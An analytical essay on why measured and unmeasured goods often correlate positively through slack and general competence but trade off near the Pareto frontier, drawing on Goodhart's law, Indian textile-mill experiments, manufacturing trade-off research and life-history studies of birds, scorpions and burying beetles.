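# Why waste and incompetence harm many goods at once, and what this says about strong optimization

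## The feasible set, slack, and the question about the optimum

In many populations, good traits tend to occur together. A badly run factory tends to produce less than its rivals, deliver late and have more of its products returned. A sick bird feeds its chicks poorly and is also more likely to die. A weak language model makes more mistakes in arithmetic and writes worse code. Mapes, New and Szwejczewski (1997), in *Performance trade‐offs in manufacturing plants*, looked for this pattern in 782 plants from the database of a British awards scheme, ranking each plant within its own industry. Plants that ranked high for added value per employee also tended to rank high for consistent quality, fast and reliable delivery, and the rate at which they introduced new products. Product variety was the only exception, as plants with a wide range tended to rank lower for added value per employee and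 for the rate of new products.

The pattern matters because nobody can measure everything they care about. Managers, breeders and school inspectors rely on a few quantities they can count and hope the rest improves too. A proxy is a quantity that people measure and then select for, reward or maximize. The true value is everything they want, and it usually includes omitted goods, which matter but are not part of the proxy. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant treats a proxy as something that people have observed to correlate with the true goal, which is why they picked it.

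Goodhart's law is the standard warning about this practice. The economist Charles Goodhart's original version says that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The everyday version is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats this as a matter of degree, where a metric that can improve a system is used so heavily that further optimization does nothing or does harm. Optimization here means any push toward high proxy scores. It is weak if the result is close to the starting point and strong if the result is far away.

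The correlation makes the proxy look safe, but the law predicts trouble for anyone who relies on it. A complete example helps show how both can hold.

### The nail factory

Wentworth's *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story of Soviet nail factories. Planners judged the factories by the number of nails they made, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The planners wanted economic value, which in Wentworth's simplified version depends on the nails' number, size and strength. Here number is the proxy, and size and strength are the omitted goods.

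Whether the number of nails is a good proxy for value depends on the decision. An extra machine affects value only by adding nails, so a manager who buys machines based only on the count will buy sensibly. But the count is a poor guide to choosing a mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails and also makes them smaller. Wentworth argues that, in general, a proxy is safe when every causal path from the factory's inputs to its true value runs through the proxy. The number of nails fails that test because their size and strength also affect value.

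The factory's feasible set is all the combinations of number, size and strength that it could reach with the resources and knowledge it has. The Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the part of the set's edge where the factory can't raise one good without lowering another. Slack is the distance between where the factory is and the frontier, so a factory with slack could get more of every good. One cause of slack is waste, meaning inputs that the factory uses up without producing any of these goods. The factory's mix is how it divides a given amount of resources or ability among the goods. For example, it could use the same steel to make a few big nails or many small ones.

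Slack changes what happens when a manager tries to maximize the number of nails. Wentworth points out that a mould picked at random is as likely to be too big as too small. If the factory has been making nails too big to use, a smaller mould yields more nails, and each is more useful, so a manager who cares only about the number of nails will improve their size by accident.

### How one factory fails at everything

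A factory can fall short on all three goods together in several ways, and the differences between them turn out to matter.

The number, size and strength of a factory's nails all depend on the same supply of steel. If a tenth of the wire rusts in an open yard, the factory has less to work with, whatever mix its manager prefers. Goods that share an input fall together when that input runs short or is wasted. Once no wire rusts, the shared input creates a trade-off between them, because steel that goes into thicker nails cannot go into more nails.

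General competence is any common cause that raises or lowers performance on many goods together. A foreman who oils the machines on schedule, trains new workers properly and spots trouble early will get more nails per shift, with fewer off-size and fewer brittle ones. Using his skill for one of these goods doesn't leave less of it for the others, though the hours he spends on one are unavailable for the rest.

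Some errors harm every good at once. A die that sits crooked in its machine jams the line, so fewer nails come out, and those that do are misshapen and snap under the hammer. Straightening the die takes a few minutes and reduces none of the three goods.

Slack can easily look like a trade-off. A factory that bends fewer nails may spend less per good nail, because a bent nail uses as much steel and labour as a straight one. But a manager might suppose that better nails must cost more because they need more inspection and care. Porter (1996), in *What Is Strategy?*, holds that manufacturers made this mistake on a large scale, believing in a trade-off between defects and costs that was an illusion created by poor operations. His example is the Japanese practice of rapid changeovers, which shortens the time a machine stands idle while workers refit it for another product. Manufacturers who adopted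 it in the 1980s lowered their costs and made their products more distinctive. Porter writes that companies can often improve on several dimensions at once as they move toward the frontier.

### Two goods on a disc

The comments under Wentworth's post simplify the problem to two goods, x and y. The feasible set is every point with x² + y² ≤ 1, a disc of radius 1. The true value is x + y, but the manager can measure only x, so x is the proxy. For the nail factory, x could stand for the number of nails and y for their strength.

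Suppose the factory starts at x = 0.2, y = 0.5, where the value is 0.7. The manager raises x and leaves y alone until the factory reaches the edge of the disc at x = √0.75 ≈ 0.87, where the value has nearly doubled to 1.37. From there, x can rise only if y falls. If the manager keeps raising x by moving along the edge to (1, 0), this adds 0.13 to x but lowers y from 0.5 to 0 and the value to 1.0.

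The same push has different results from different starting points:

| Start (x, y) | Value at the start | Value on reaching the edge | Highest value on the way | Value at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5) | 0.70 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

Whether strong optimization leaves a factory worse off than before depends on where it starts. The factory in the first row rises from 0.7 to 1.0, though it would have done better to stop at the frontier. The factory in the second row was more competent to begin with, and it ends with a lower value than it started with. In the quarter of the disc where neither good is negative, a full push toward x produces a net loss from every start with a value above 1, and these starts cover about 36% of the quarter's area. In the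 third row, the value keeps rising for a while after the factory reaches the frontier, because the starting mix had far too little x.

Slack by itself doesn't explain why good things go together. If factories are spread evenly over that quarter disc, most of them have plenty of slack, yet the correlation between x and y is about −0.30. This is because the edge is round, so factories with a very high x have little room for y, and vice versa.

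A positive correlation needs factories that differ more in their distance from the origin than in their direction from it, which is to say more in how much they achieve overall than in their mix. Keep only the slice of the disc between 30 and 60 degrees, where no factory has a very lopsided mix, spread the points evenly again, and the correlation is about +0.66. If distance r and direction θ vary independently, the exact condition for a positive correlation is

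E[r²] / E[r]² > E[cos θ] · E[sin θ] / E[cos θ · sin θ],

where E stands for the average over all the factories. The left side grows as factories differ more in distance, and the right side, in these two examples, is larger where they differ more in direction. For both populations the left side is 1.125. The right side is 1.27 for the full quarter and 1.02 for the slice.

Both populations have the same feasible set, with the same edge, and a manager who maximizes x ends at (1, 0) in either. So on the disc, the sign of the correlation depends on where the factories are.

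x is a plausible proxy because it correlates with the true value, x + y. This correlation is about 0.59 in the full quarter disc, even though x and y are negatively correlated with each other, partly because x is one of the two terms in the sum. When one reader proposed confining the factories to the circle itself, with no interior, Wentworth objected that it would then be unclear why anyone had thought x a good proxy. His objection holds up, because a proxy looks good mostly among systems with slack. For points spread evenly along the quarter circle, the correlation between x and the true value drops to about 0.20.

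### Do real systems have slack?

How reassuring the first part of the push is depends on where real factories start. Wentworth expects most real systems to start at a Pareto optimum. He argues that businesses track key performance indicators, which for the nail factory would be number, size and strength. If a change obviously improves one of them and harms none, everyone agrees to it at once and the factory adopts it. The remaining changes are contentious, such as trade-offs between more nails and bigger nails, and the sales and quality departments fight over them until they settle on a compromise. By then the factory has run out of changes that improve one indicator without harming another, but the compromise probably isn't the best one.

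If Wentworth is right, pushing for a higher nail count does some harm immediately. He writes that it will harm all the other objectives, but Pareto optimality guarantees harm to only at least one. Net harm may still take a while to appear. A needlessly perfectionist factory makes too few nails, so pressure to make more helps overall until the factory passes the best mix of objectives.

This is slightly at odds with his own remark about the circle. If nearly all factories were already on the frontier, the count would not seem a good proxy. The two claims are consistent if people came to trust the proxy earlier or elsewhere, for instance when the factory was young and wasteful, or when comparing the factory with worse ones.

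A reader makes the opposite complaint in a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* by Thomas (2023), a post mainly about failures caused by random measurement error. He objects to a model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021). In that model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and people want more of each. A state is feasible if its total cost stays within a limit, and the cost rises with every attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this to prove that pushing for some of the attributes can end very badly for the rest. The reader finds the result unsurprising and perhaps misleading. He grants that all the attributes cannot increase at once on the frontier. But in his reading the model rules out such gains everywhere, which is plainly false of the things people care about in the real world.

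This goes too far as a description of the model. A state whose cost is below the limit has slack, so all its attributes can rise together. The disc is a small version of the same model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an example of a system that recommends online content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these attributes must sum to no more than 100. As the system optimizes for the first two, total utility rises, levels off and then falls.

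The objection has more force against another feature of the model. Every attribute uses up resources, so more of one good never makes another easier to produce, though in reality it sometimes does. Suppose that stronger nails jam the machines less often, so that some strength helps the count. The feasible set might then be a tilted oval such as x² − xy + y² ≤ 1 instead of the disc, where x is the count and y is strength. The largest possible count on that oval is about 1.15, where strength is about 0.58. A manager who cared only about the count would choose that point, which lowers strength but not to zero, and gives a value of 1.73 out of a possible 2.

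Rosenzweig and Easton (2010), in *Tradeoffs in Manufacturing?*, pooled two decades of research and found that manufacturers, on average, do not report trade-offs among quality, delivery, flexibility and cost. Together with the British rankings, this is decent evidence that plants that do well on one measure tend to do well on others. It is much weaker evidence of slack, because a plant with newer machines and better-trained people has a larger feasible set and can beat a poorer plant on every measure even if neither wastes anything. Such studies might also miss trade-offs that exist. *Zero-sum and frontier trade-offs* (2011) argues that trade-offs at the frontier should appear only after a plant has achieved some compatibility among its capabilities, and that correlation or regression alone cannot establish whether they are present.

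Porter's history is harder to reconcile with Wentworth's argument, which covers improvements that are obviously free. The managers who believed in a trade-off between defects and costs did not find theirs obvious. A field experiment in Indian textile mills found unused improvements of the same kind, so the problem was not peculiar to the 1980s. Whether a factory has slack depends on whose knowledge defines the feasible set. A factory may well be on the frontier given what its own managers know, but far inside it given what other people in the industry know. An optimizer that knows more than the managers would find slack where they saw none.

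A system's starting point matters most early in a push. Slack is finite, so anyone who keeps raising the count will eventually reach the frontier, even in a wasteful factory. If the goods were correlated because rusting wire and crooked dies harmed them all, repairs remove that correlation, and the goods begin to compete once the repairs are done. Part of the correlation may last if each good helps produce the other. When measured and omitted goods rise and fall together, one therefore has to ask what causes the correlation and whether it survives a strong push toward the measured good alone.

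## Indian textile mills: fewer defects, less stock, more output

An experiment can reveal slack that a comparison of good and bad factories can't, because it can change how people run a factory while the building and most of the machines stay the same. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants at large Indian weaving firms and compared them with a control group.

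The firms had about 270 employees and $7.5 million in yearly sales on average, which put them in the top 1 percent of Indian manufacturers, according to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. Even so, the factory floors were often dirty and disorganized. Oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours were so common that 19 percent of the workforce was employed in checking and mending cloth. A page of the article reproduced in Verhoogen's (2017) slides describes months of excess yarn in most plants, usually kept in several places and often without a proper storage system.

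The sample was 17 firms around Mumbai with 28 plants. Consultants first spent about 15 days over a month in each plant. They set up regular measurement of output, efficiency, quality, inventory and energy use, and gave every plant an analysis with recommendations. Only the 11 treatment firms then got intensive help, at about 15 days a month per plant for four months. This help covered 38 practices standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as keeping the floor tidy, recording defects by type and reviewing the records daily, and paying bonuses for performance. Later, both groups got about a day and a half of light advice a month in exchange for their data. Since the control plants also received the diagnosis and recommendations, the difference between the two groups is probably smaller than the difference between consulting and none at all.

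Defects in the treatment plants fell by 43 percent according to the published estimate, or roughly 50 percent according to J-PAL. Yarn stocks fell by about a fifth. Output rose by 9.4 percent, and productivity, or output relative to inputs, rose by 16.6 percent within the first year. The sample was only 17 firms, so chance is a real concern. For defects, a significance test reproduced by Verhoogen gives p = 0.01, so a difference at least that large would turn up about once in a hundred times if the consulting had no effect. The researchers estimated from these other changes that profits rose by about $325,000 per plant per year. Within three years, the treatment firms had opened more new plants than the control firms.

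Quality, stock, output and productivity all improved together, as we would expect if the mills had slack. J-PAL attributes the extra output to fewer defects, routine maintenance that reduced machine downtime, and bonuses that raised attendance and effort. The consultants introduced the practices behind these changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If people worked harder to earn the bonuses, some of the gain may also have come at the workers' expense, a loss that none of the four measures would capture.

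### From one broken thread to a late order

Suppose a thread snaps on a loom and the weaver doesn't notice for a metre. That metre has used as much yarn, labour and machine time as a good one. An inspector has to find the flaw, and then a mender either spends several minutes repairing it by hand or scraps the metre. If the metre is scrapped, the mill has to weave a replacement on a loom that should already be working on the next order, so that order runs late too. The manager can't predict how many metres will fail, so he buys more yarn than the order needs and keeps some finished cloth in reserve. Both tie up money and floor space. If the yarn in the storeroom isn't labelled, a worker can easily pick up the wrong shade and spoil more cloth.

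An example with invented numbers shows how much of this a mill can save by weaving more carefully. The mill weaves 10,000 metres a week from 2,500 kg of yarn. Its menders repair three out of four flawed metres, spending six minutes on each, and scrap the rest. In a bad week, the share of flawed metres doubles. The mill has promised a customer 9,400 metres every week.

| | One metre in five flawed | One metre in ten flawed |
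|---|---|---|
| Flawed metres | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours of mending | 150 | 75 |
| Metres scrapped | 500 | 250 |
| Yarn lost in scrap | 125 kg | 62.5 kg |
| Metres fit to sell | 9,500 | 9,750 |
| Metres fit to sell in a bad week | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Reserve needed to get through one bad week | 400 metres | none |

Halving the flaws improves every row. Mending and scrap fall by half and the mill no longer needs a reserve, but it has only 2.6 percent more cloth to sell. In a mill like this one, a 9.4 percent rise in output would need other causes too, such as better maintenance and attendance.

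In general, if a mill weaves W metres, a share f of them has flaws, and the menders rescue a share m of those, then

metres fit to sell = W × (1 − f × (1 − m)),

hours of mending = W × f × m / 10.

A higher f means less cloth to sell and more hours of mending. If mills differ mainly in f, those that sell the most cloth per loom will also have the best quality, the lowest costs and the most reliable deliveries.

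The remaining gains shrink as f approaches zero. With one flawed metre in fifty, the mill has 9,950 metres to sell, and flawless weaving would add only 50 more. A manager who wants a bigger increase has to try something else, such as running the looms faster. Suppose running them a tenth faster strains the threads so much that one metre in five has a flaw again. The mill now weaves 11,000 metres, scraps 550 and sells 10,450. Mending takes 165 hours instead of 15, and about 16 percent of the cloth that reaches the customer is mended, up from 1.5 percent. If head office counts only the metres sold, it will rank this as the mill's best week so far.

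The fast mill has as many flaws per metre as the careless mill in the table, but its flaws come from its speed. The careless mill can remove its flaws and also sell more cloth, while the fast mill would have to slow down and sell less, unless someone finds a better way to weave at that speed.

### Why the owners had not made these changes

The mills seem to have gone without these practices mainly because their owners lacked information, though J-PAL describes the evidence for this as speculative. Some of the practices were simple and already widespread, such as measuring defects, machine downtime and inventory. Owners who didn't use them apparently didn't believe they would raise profits. Owners often didn't know about less common practices, such as daily factory meetings, standard operating procedures and limits on stock. Bloom and colleagues also conclude that a lack of information was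 the main reason.

Competition hadn't driven the badly run mills out of business, apparently because limits on managers' time held back the better firms' growth. A better firm can take a worse firm's customers only by growing.

This weakens Wentworth's claim that businesses adopt harmless improvements immediately. His argument depends on someone already tracking the indicators. If a mill doesn't record its defects, nobody has a figure to improve, and its sales and quality departments can't argue over an unmeasured trade-off.

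Limiting the claim to obvious improvements still doesn't support his conclusion that most real systems start at a Pareto optimum. Non-obvious improvements would also have to be rare, and the mills had plenty of them.

A better defence is that the changes weren't really free. Each treatment plant received about 75 days of consulting before the light phase began, and its owners paid nothing for it. They could not easily have bought the same help cheaply, since low-priced consultants in India were of poor quality, according to a footnote that Verhoogen reproduces. The mills therefore had less slack than the results suggest, if slack means what the owners could have improved on their own. They still had some, because managers could have labelled the yarn without a consultant.

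For *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues went back to the firms nine years after the experiment. The treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control plants. Two of the most common reasons given for dropping practices were that managers had left and that directors were short of time.

The lapses could mean that slack returns when the person who kept the defect records leaves. They could also mean that some of the practices were never worth a director's time, in which case dropping them was sensible. The return visit doesn't show which explanation is right, because the researchers didn't have the budget to measure long-run profits or productivity. Many of the practices did spread between plants within the same firm, where the owners had seen the results for themselves, though few spread between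 firms. The spread within firms is some evidence that many of the practices were worth keeping, because owners would have had little reason to extend them if they were more trouble than they were worth.

### Must a factory choose between quality, cost, speed and flexibility?

Researchers in operations management have debated whether a factory must choose between goals since 1969, when Wickham Skinner argued in *Manufacturing: Missing Link in Corporate Strategy* that it must. He wrote that a plant designed for low cost won't also be the best at fast delivery or at making many different products, just as an engineer can't design one plane that carries hundreds of passengers, breaks the sound barrier and lands on an aircraft carrier.

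Ferdows and De Meyer (1990), in *Lasting Improvements in Manufacturing Performance*, thought that a factory could build up several strengths if it did so in the right order. They compared this to pouring a cone of sand, which can get taller only if its base keeps getting wider. Quality is the base, so managers should work on it first, then on dependable delivery, then speed and finally cost, without letting up on the earlier ones. The invented mill shows why this order might work. A manager who doesn't know how many metres of cloth will fail can't promise a delivery date. If he cuts the reserve of cloth to save money before he has reduced the flaws, the next bad week makes an order late.

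Schmenner and Swink (1998), in *On Theory in Operations Management*, proposed a way for both views to be right. They distinguished a plant's asset frontier, the best it could do with its buildings and machines, from its operating frontier, the best it can do with those and its current methods. A plant far inside these frontiers can improve on several measures at once. As it nears the asset frontier, each further gain takes more resources, improvements on one measure help the others less, and trade-offs become important. The Mumbai consultants improved the mills' methods and left most of the machines alone, so in these terms they brought the mills closer to the asset frontier.

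The textile experiment supports the part of this theory about plants with a lot of slack. It offers hardly any evidence about plants near the frontier, because the treatment mills probably never reached it. According to Verhoogen's slides, many American car plants cut their defects by over 90 percent after adopting lean production, a system for removing waste. A mill that has cut its defects by 43 percent may well still be far from the frontier, although cars and cloth are different products.

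Surveys cover far more plants, but researchers have drawn very different conclusions from them, so *Tradeoffs in Manufacturing?* pooled them in a meta-analysis. It found that manufacturers on average do not report trade-offs, which fits the sand cone model better than Skinner's view. But an average can hide trade-offs at plants close to the frontier, which matter most here. Suppose that quality and low cost have a correlation of +0.4 in four fifths of the samples, where the plants have slack, and −0.3 in the remaining fifth, where the plants are close to the frontier. A reader who saw only the average, +0.26, would conclude that good plants don't face a trade-off. The survey answers may also be unreliable, because a manager who is proud of his plant may rate everything about it highly.

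Sarmiento, Sarkis and Byrne (2010), in *Manufacturing capabilities and performance*, reviewed how earlier papers had tested the trade-off model and its rivals, and stress that researchers need to be consistent about the level at which they test a theory. This matters because Skinner's claim is about the choices open to one plant, while a survey usually compares different plants at one time. In the invented example, the careless mill sells 9,500 metres with one metre in five flawed, and the careful mill sells 9,950 with one in fifty flawed. A survey of the two would show higher quality alongside higher output. If the careful mill then speeds up its looms, its output rises and its quality falls. Both results are correct, but only the comparison within one mill tests Skinner's claim.

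Trade-offs do show up between plants that have made different basic choices. Plants that use different production processes, such as small batches or a continuous line, show a strong trade-off between low cost and customization. Once a plant has settled on a process, the trade-off can change or disappear. The exception for product variety in the British rankings looks similar. But the differences in these plants' mix don't show how close any of them is to the frontier.

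None of this evidence establishes that plants nearer the frontier show the trade-offs that Schmenner and Swink predict. Trade-offs are certain on the frontier itself, by definition, but it is unclear whether many real plants get close enough for this to matter, and which goods suffer when they do. To find out, researchers would have to estimate each plant's distance from the frontier separately from its results, then follow the best plants over several years as their managers push for more output.

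## Birds and beetles: when a trade-off shows up as a positive correlation

Biologists can run a test that is hard to arrange in a factory. To find out how raising an extra chick affects the parents' survival, an ecologist can add one to the nest and check whether the parents are still alive a year later.

Within a species, the animals that breed more are often the ones that survive better. Life-history theory, the branch of biology about how organisms divide their resources between growth, breeding and survival, predicts the opposite. Energy that a bird uses to make eggs or collect caterpillars for its chicks can't also go into fighting infection or surviving the winter, so animals that breed more should die sooner.

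Van Noordwijk and de Jong (1986), in *Acquisition and Allocation of Resources*, explained this puzzle with an analogy to family spending. Families with expensive houses tend to own expensive cars, even though money spent on a house can't also buy a car, because families differ more in how much money they have than in how they divide it. Suppose one family has $100,000 for a house and a car, another has $400,000, and both spend four fifths of it on the house. The richer family gets a better house and a better car, but neither family can spend more on its car without spending less on its house.

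### Acquisition and allocation

In van Noordwijk and de Jong's model, an animal acquires an amount A of a resource such as energy. It spends a fraction B of this on reproduction, R, and the rest on survival, S:

R = BA, S = (1 − B)A.

B is how an animal divides what it has acquired (A) between reproduction (R) and survival (S). R and S always add up to A, so with A fixed, each extra unit of reproduction means one less unit of survival. Unlike the textile mills, the animals waste nothing, so none has slack given what it has acquired.

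Suppose A and B vary independently from animal to animal, with averages Ā and B̄ and standard deviations σ_A and σ_B. The covariance of R and S, which has the same sign as their correlation, is the average of RS minus the average of R times the average of S. Since A and B are independent, the average of RS is

E[RS] = E[B(1 − B)] · E[A²] = (B̄(1 − B̄) − σ_B²)(Ā² + σ_A²).

The averages of R and S are B̄Ā and (1 − B̄)Ā. Subtracting their product gives

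cov(R, S) = B̄(1 − B̄)σ_A² − Ā²σ_B² − σ_A²σ_B².

The positive term grows as animals differ more in how much they acquire. The term Ā²σ_B², which is subtracted, grows as they differ more in how they divide it. The last term is usually small.

Take two populations in which Ā = 10, B̄ = 0.5 and σ_B = 0.05. They differ only in how much acquisition varies:

| | Unequal acquisition | Similar acquisition |
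|---|---|---|
| σ_A | 2 | 0.5 |
| Covariance of R and S | +0.74 | −0.19 |
| Correlation of R and S | +0.59 | −0.60 |
| Change in S if an animal with fixed A raises R by 1 | −1 | −1 |

Each animal faces the same trade-off in both populations, but the correlation has opposite signs. It crosses zero when σ_A is about 1, which is 10 percent of average acquisition. The spread in B is also 10 percent of its average. So when animals split their resources evenly on average, the correlation is positive if acquisition varies proportionally more than allocation. The correlation depended on distance and direction in a similar way on the quarter disc.

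A breeder can rely on the positive correlation when he selects among animals, but not when he changes how an animal divides what it has acquired. If acquisition is unequal and he picks animals whose reproduction is one unit above average, their survival spending will also be about 0.59 units above average, because most of them acquired more. If he gets an animal to put one more unit into reproduction, it has one unit less for survival. In both populations, an animal with a given A reproduces most when B = 1, which leaves nothing for survival.

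### Adding chicks to a nest

Perrins and Moss (1975), in *Reproductive Rates in the Great Tit*, enlarged some broods and reduced others. A bird that lays many eggs may be in good condition or have a good territory, so comparing naturally large and small broods also compares strong and weak parents. Changing the number of chicks each pair must raise can separate the effect of brood size from the effects of condition and territory. Perrins and Moss suggested that birds adjust their breeding to their own quality or to that of their territory.

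This might help explain why great tits in Wytham Wood, near Oxford, laid 8.53 eggs on average when the most productive clutch size was 12 (Boyce and Perrins, 1987, *Optimizing Great Tit Clutch Size in a Fluctuating Environment*). If the birds that lay 12 eggs are mostly those that can feed 12 chicks, a bird that normally lays eight would not benefit from laying 12. Boyce and Perrins also considered other explanations, including the harm breeding does to the parents.

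*No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis* (Winder, Simons and Burke, 2025) makes a much broader comparison. It collects 78 estimates, from 30 species in the wild, of how brood size relates to parents' survival to the next year. Of these, 58 came from experiments that changed the size of the brood and 20 from observations of natural differences.

The two kinds of study found opposite effects. For a brood a fifth larger than the species' average, the estimates imply that the parents' odds of survival were about 5 percent lower if an experimenter had enlarged the brood, and about 8 percent higher if the parents had produced the larger brood themselves. Both estimates are statistically distinguishable from zero, but only barely. When Winder and colleagues counted extra eggs without adjusting for the species' usual clutch, neither effect was distinguishable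 from zero, but the difference between them still was.

The comparison is imperfect because only 10 of the 28 species in the experiments also appear in the observational data. The positive correlation might also have a different cause. Some birds may already be in poor health in their last year, which would lower both the number of eggs they lay and their chance of survival.

The paper's title overstates its results, since the experiments did find a survival cost. Winder and colleagues argue that this cost is too small to explain why birds don't lay more eggs. They estimated that each extra chick lowers a parent's odds of survival by about 5 percent, and calculated that birds raising larger broods throughout their lives would generally gain more offspring than they lost by dying earlier. But with a drop of about 14 percent, near the pessimistic end of their estimate, larger broods reduced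 lifetime reproduction in almost all cases. The calculation also leaves out other possible costs, such as weaker chicks and less successful breeding in later years.

The results seem to depend heavily on how far an experiment pushes the parents. The effects were strongest in species with small clutches, where one extra chick adds proportionally more work. Feeding three chicks instead of two is 50 percent more work, while feeding twelve instead of eleven is only about 9 percent more. Winder and colleagues conclude that the harm to parents shows up only when they have to exceed their species' natural limits. If so, even a careful study of ordinary broods could miss a harm that would become serious if the parents were pushed harder.

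An enlarged brood tests the trade-off only if the parents work harder for it. *Trade‐offs in avian parental care* (McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 brood experiments and found that parents generally increased their care when broods grew and reduced it by more when broods shrank. McKinnon and colleagues warn, however, that changing the brood may have side effects, such as altering how parents perceive the risk from predators. The experiments also don't hold A fixed. A parent might feed the extra chick by foraging for longer instead of eating less itself, and exhaustion or danger could then shorten the parent's life.

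### Scorpions and burying beetles

The brood experiments show that observation and intervention can give different results, but they don't establish that unequal acquisition is the reason. The formula predicts more specifically that the trade-off should be easy to see where animals have similar amounts of resources, and hard to see where the amounts differ widely.

In *Offspring Size-Number Trade-Offs in Scorpions*, Brown (2003) adapted the model to the choice between many small offspring and fewer large ones. Here the resource is what a mother invests in her young. Brown used 30 datasets from 10 species, some sampled across several populations or years. As predicted, the trade-off was strong where mothers varied little in how much they invested compared with how they divided it. The pattern also appeared within one species, *Centruroides vittatus*, and it remained when Brown adjusted for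 mothers' size.

These data tested whether real animals fit the formula's assumptions closely enough for its prediction to be useful, and the scorpions did. The data could not have disproved the covariance calculation itself, because the formula is only algebra. But Brown did not manipulate the mothers' investment. An experimenter who controls what each mother receives can rule out more alternative explanations.

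Burying beetles are convenient for this. They breed on the carcass of a small animal such as a mouse, which is the only food their larvae have, so a researcher can choose the family's budget by choosing the mouse. Richardson and Smiseth (2018), in *Effects of variation in resource acquisition during different stages of the life cycle*, did this with 187 females of the species *Nicrophorus vespilloides*. They also varied how much each female ate at two earlier stages of her life:

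| Stage | Low resources | High resources |
|---|---|---|
| As a larva | Removed from food at 100–150 mg | Removed from food at 200–250 mg |
| As an adult, in the week before breeding | No food | Three meals |
| At breeding | Mouse of 3–8 g | Mouse of 23–28 g |

Females had a high or low level at each stage, which gave eight groups. When the larvae left the carcass, the researchers counted them and calculated their average weight.

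Richardson and Smiseth had expected females with more larvae to have heavier ones, but across all females they found no clear relationship between number and weight. When they accounted for each female's resources, a trade-off appeared, but only on small carcasses, where larger broods had lighter larvae. Females with large carcasses raised more and heavier larvae than females with small carcasses, so combining the groups had hidden the trade-off. Food at the two earlier stages had no significant effect on the trade-off.

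On the large carcasses, there may have been no trade-off between the number and size of larvae. In 90 of the 106 broods there, the larvae left before they had finished the meat. They had apparently grown large enough to leave, so a mother could have raised another larva without making the others smaller. The uneaten meat was slack, which would presumably disappear if someone kept adding larvae. In an earlier experiment by Smiseth and colleagues, the large carcasses weighed only 15 to 20 g, and the relationship between number and size on them was still negative, though weaker than on small carcasses.

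Two other trade-offs didn't appear even after Richardson and Smiseth accounted for resources. Females that laid more eggs didn't lay smaller ones, and females that raised heavier broods didn't die sooner. Laying eggs may not deplete these beetles much because they can feed from the carcass first. Breeding might shorten their lives in the wild but not in a safe laboratory if, for example, it weakens their defences against infections.

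In another experiment, each parent received a carcass of about 11 g and 15 larvae, so all parents had similar resources and work. In *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality*, Pilakouta, Hanlon and Smiseth (2024) reanalysed the data and found that parents that stayed with their larvae longer tended to live longer afterwards. They take this as a sign that some parents were in better shape. The evidence is fairly weak, since they tested several relationships and this one was no longer statistically significant when they accounted for body size. The total amount of care they observed had no relationship with lifespan.

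"Quality" also becomes too easy an explanation if it covers any advantage that nobody has measured. It can then account for every positive correlation, and no result could count against it. Brown's comparison and the carcass experiment are more convincing because they link the sign of the correlation to something researchers measured or controlled.

### Where the model is too simple

The uneaten mice violate the model's assumption that an animal spends everything it acquires. The assumption that A and B are independent can also fail. Suppose every animal first sets aside about 5 units for survival and spends the rest on reproduction. An animal that acquires 8 units puts 3 into reproduction, and one that acquires 12 puts in 7. The richer animal reproduces more but is no more likely to survive.

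If the amount set aside varies a little, independently of acquisition, the correlation between reproduction and survival is negative however unequal acquisition is. With σ_A = 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the amount set aside, the correlation is about −0.24, compared with +0.59 in the original model for the same spread in acquisition. Unequal acquisition therefore produces a positive correlation only if the animals that acquire more put some of the extra into both goods.

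The model also divides a single resource only once. Real organisms may divide their energy between growth and reproduction, then divide the reproductive share again, as Worley, Houle and Barrett (2003) describe in *Consequences of Hierarchical Allocation for the Evolution of Life-History Traits*. Suppose every bird acquires exactly 10 units, but the share for reproduction averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each bird then divides that share between making eggs and feeding chicks, and the fraction for eggs averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Although every bird acquired the same amount, spending on eggs and spending on chicks will have a correlation of +0.59, because birds that spend less on their own survival tend to spend more on both.

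Anyone who measured only the eggs and the feeding would mistake these birds for better ones. Pilakouta and colleagues measured how long their beetles lived partly to avoid this mistake. A popular explanation for missing trade-offs is that resources are divided in several stages, but Gascoigne, Uwera Nalukwago and Barbosa note that researchers had often used this explanation without directly testing how those stages affect the correlations.

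Equal amounts of food may not mean equal resources either. In the water flea *Daphnia pulicaria*, good traits are still positively correlated after researchers control for acquisition, because some individuals use their food better. Van Noordwijk and de Jong let A include how efficiently an animal converts what it takes in, which makes the model more realistic but A harder to measure.

### Why animals differ so much in acquisition

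Genetics provides one reason to expect positive correlations to be common. Houle (1991) argued in *Genetic Covariance of Fitness Correlates* that many genes affect acquisition and fewer affect allocation. To have energy to spend, an animal must find food, digest it and keep parasites from taking a share, and a fault in any of these leaves it with less for everything. Far fewer genes may affect how it divides that energy.

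Suppose, for example, that 40 genes affect acquisition and 10 affect allocation, and that each gene contributes the same amount of variation relative to the trait's average. On that relative scale, the variance in acquisition will be four times the variance in allocation, as in the population with unequal acquisition above. The correlation is again about +0.59, even though every animal faces a strict trade-off.

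A positive genetic correlation is therefore poor evidence that two traits don't compete. According to Pilakouta and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Chang and colleagues (2024) found no evidence of life-history trade-offs at the genetic level and an overall positive genetic correlation between survival and other life-history traits. Under Houle's argument, enough variation in acquisition would produce this result despite trade-offs, but the result would look much the same if the trade-offs were weak or absent.

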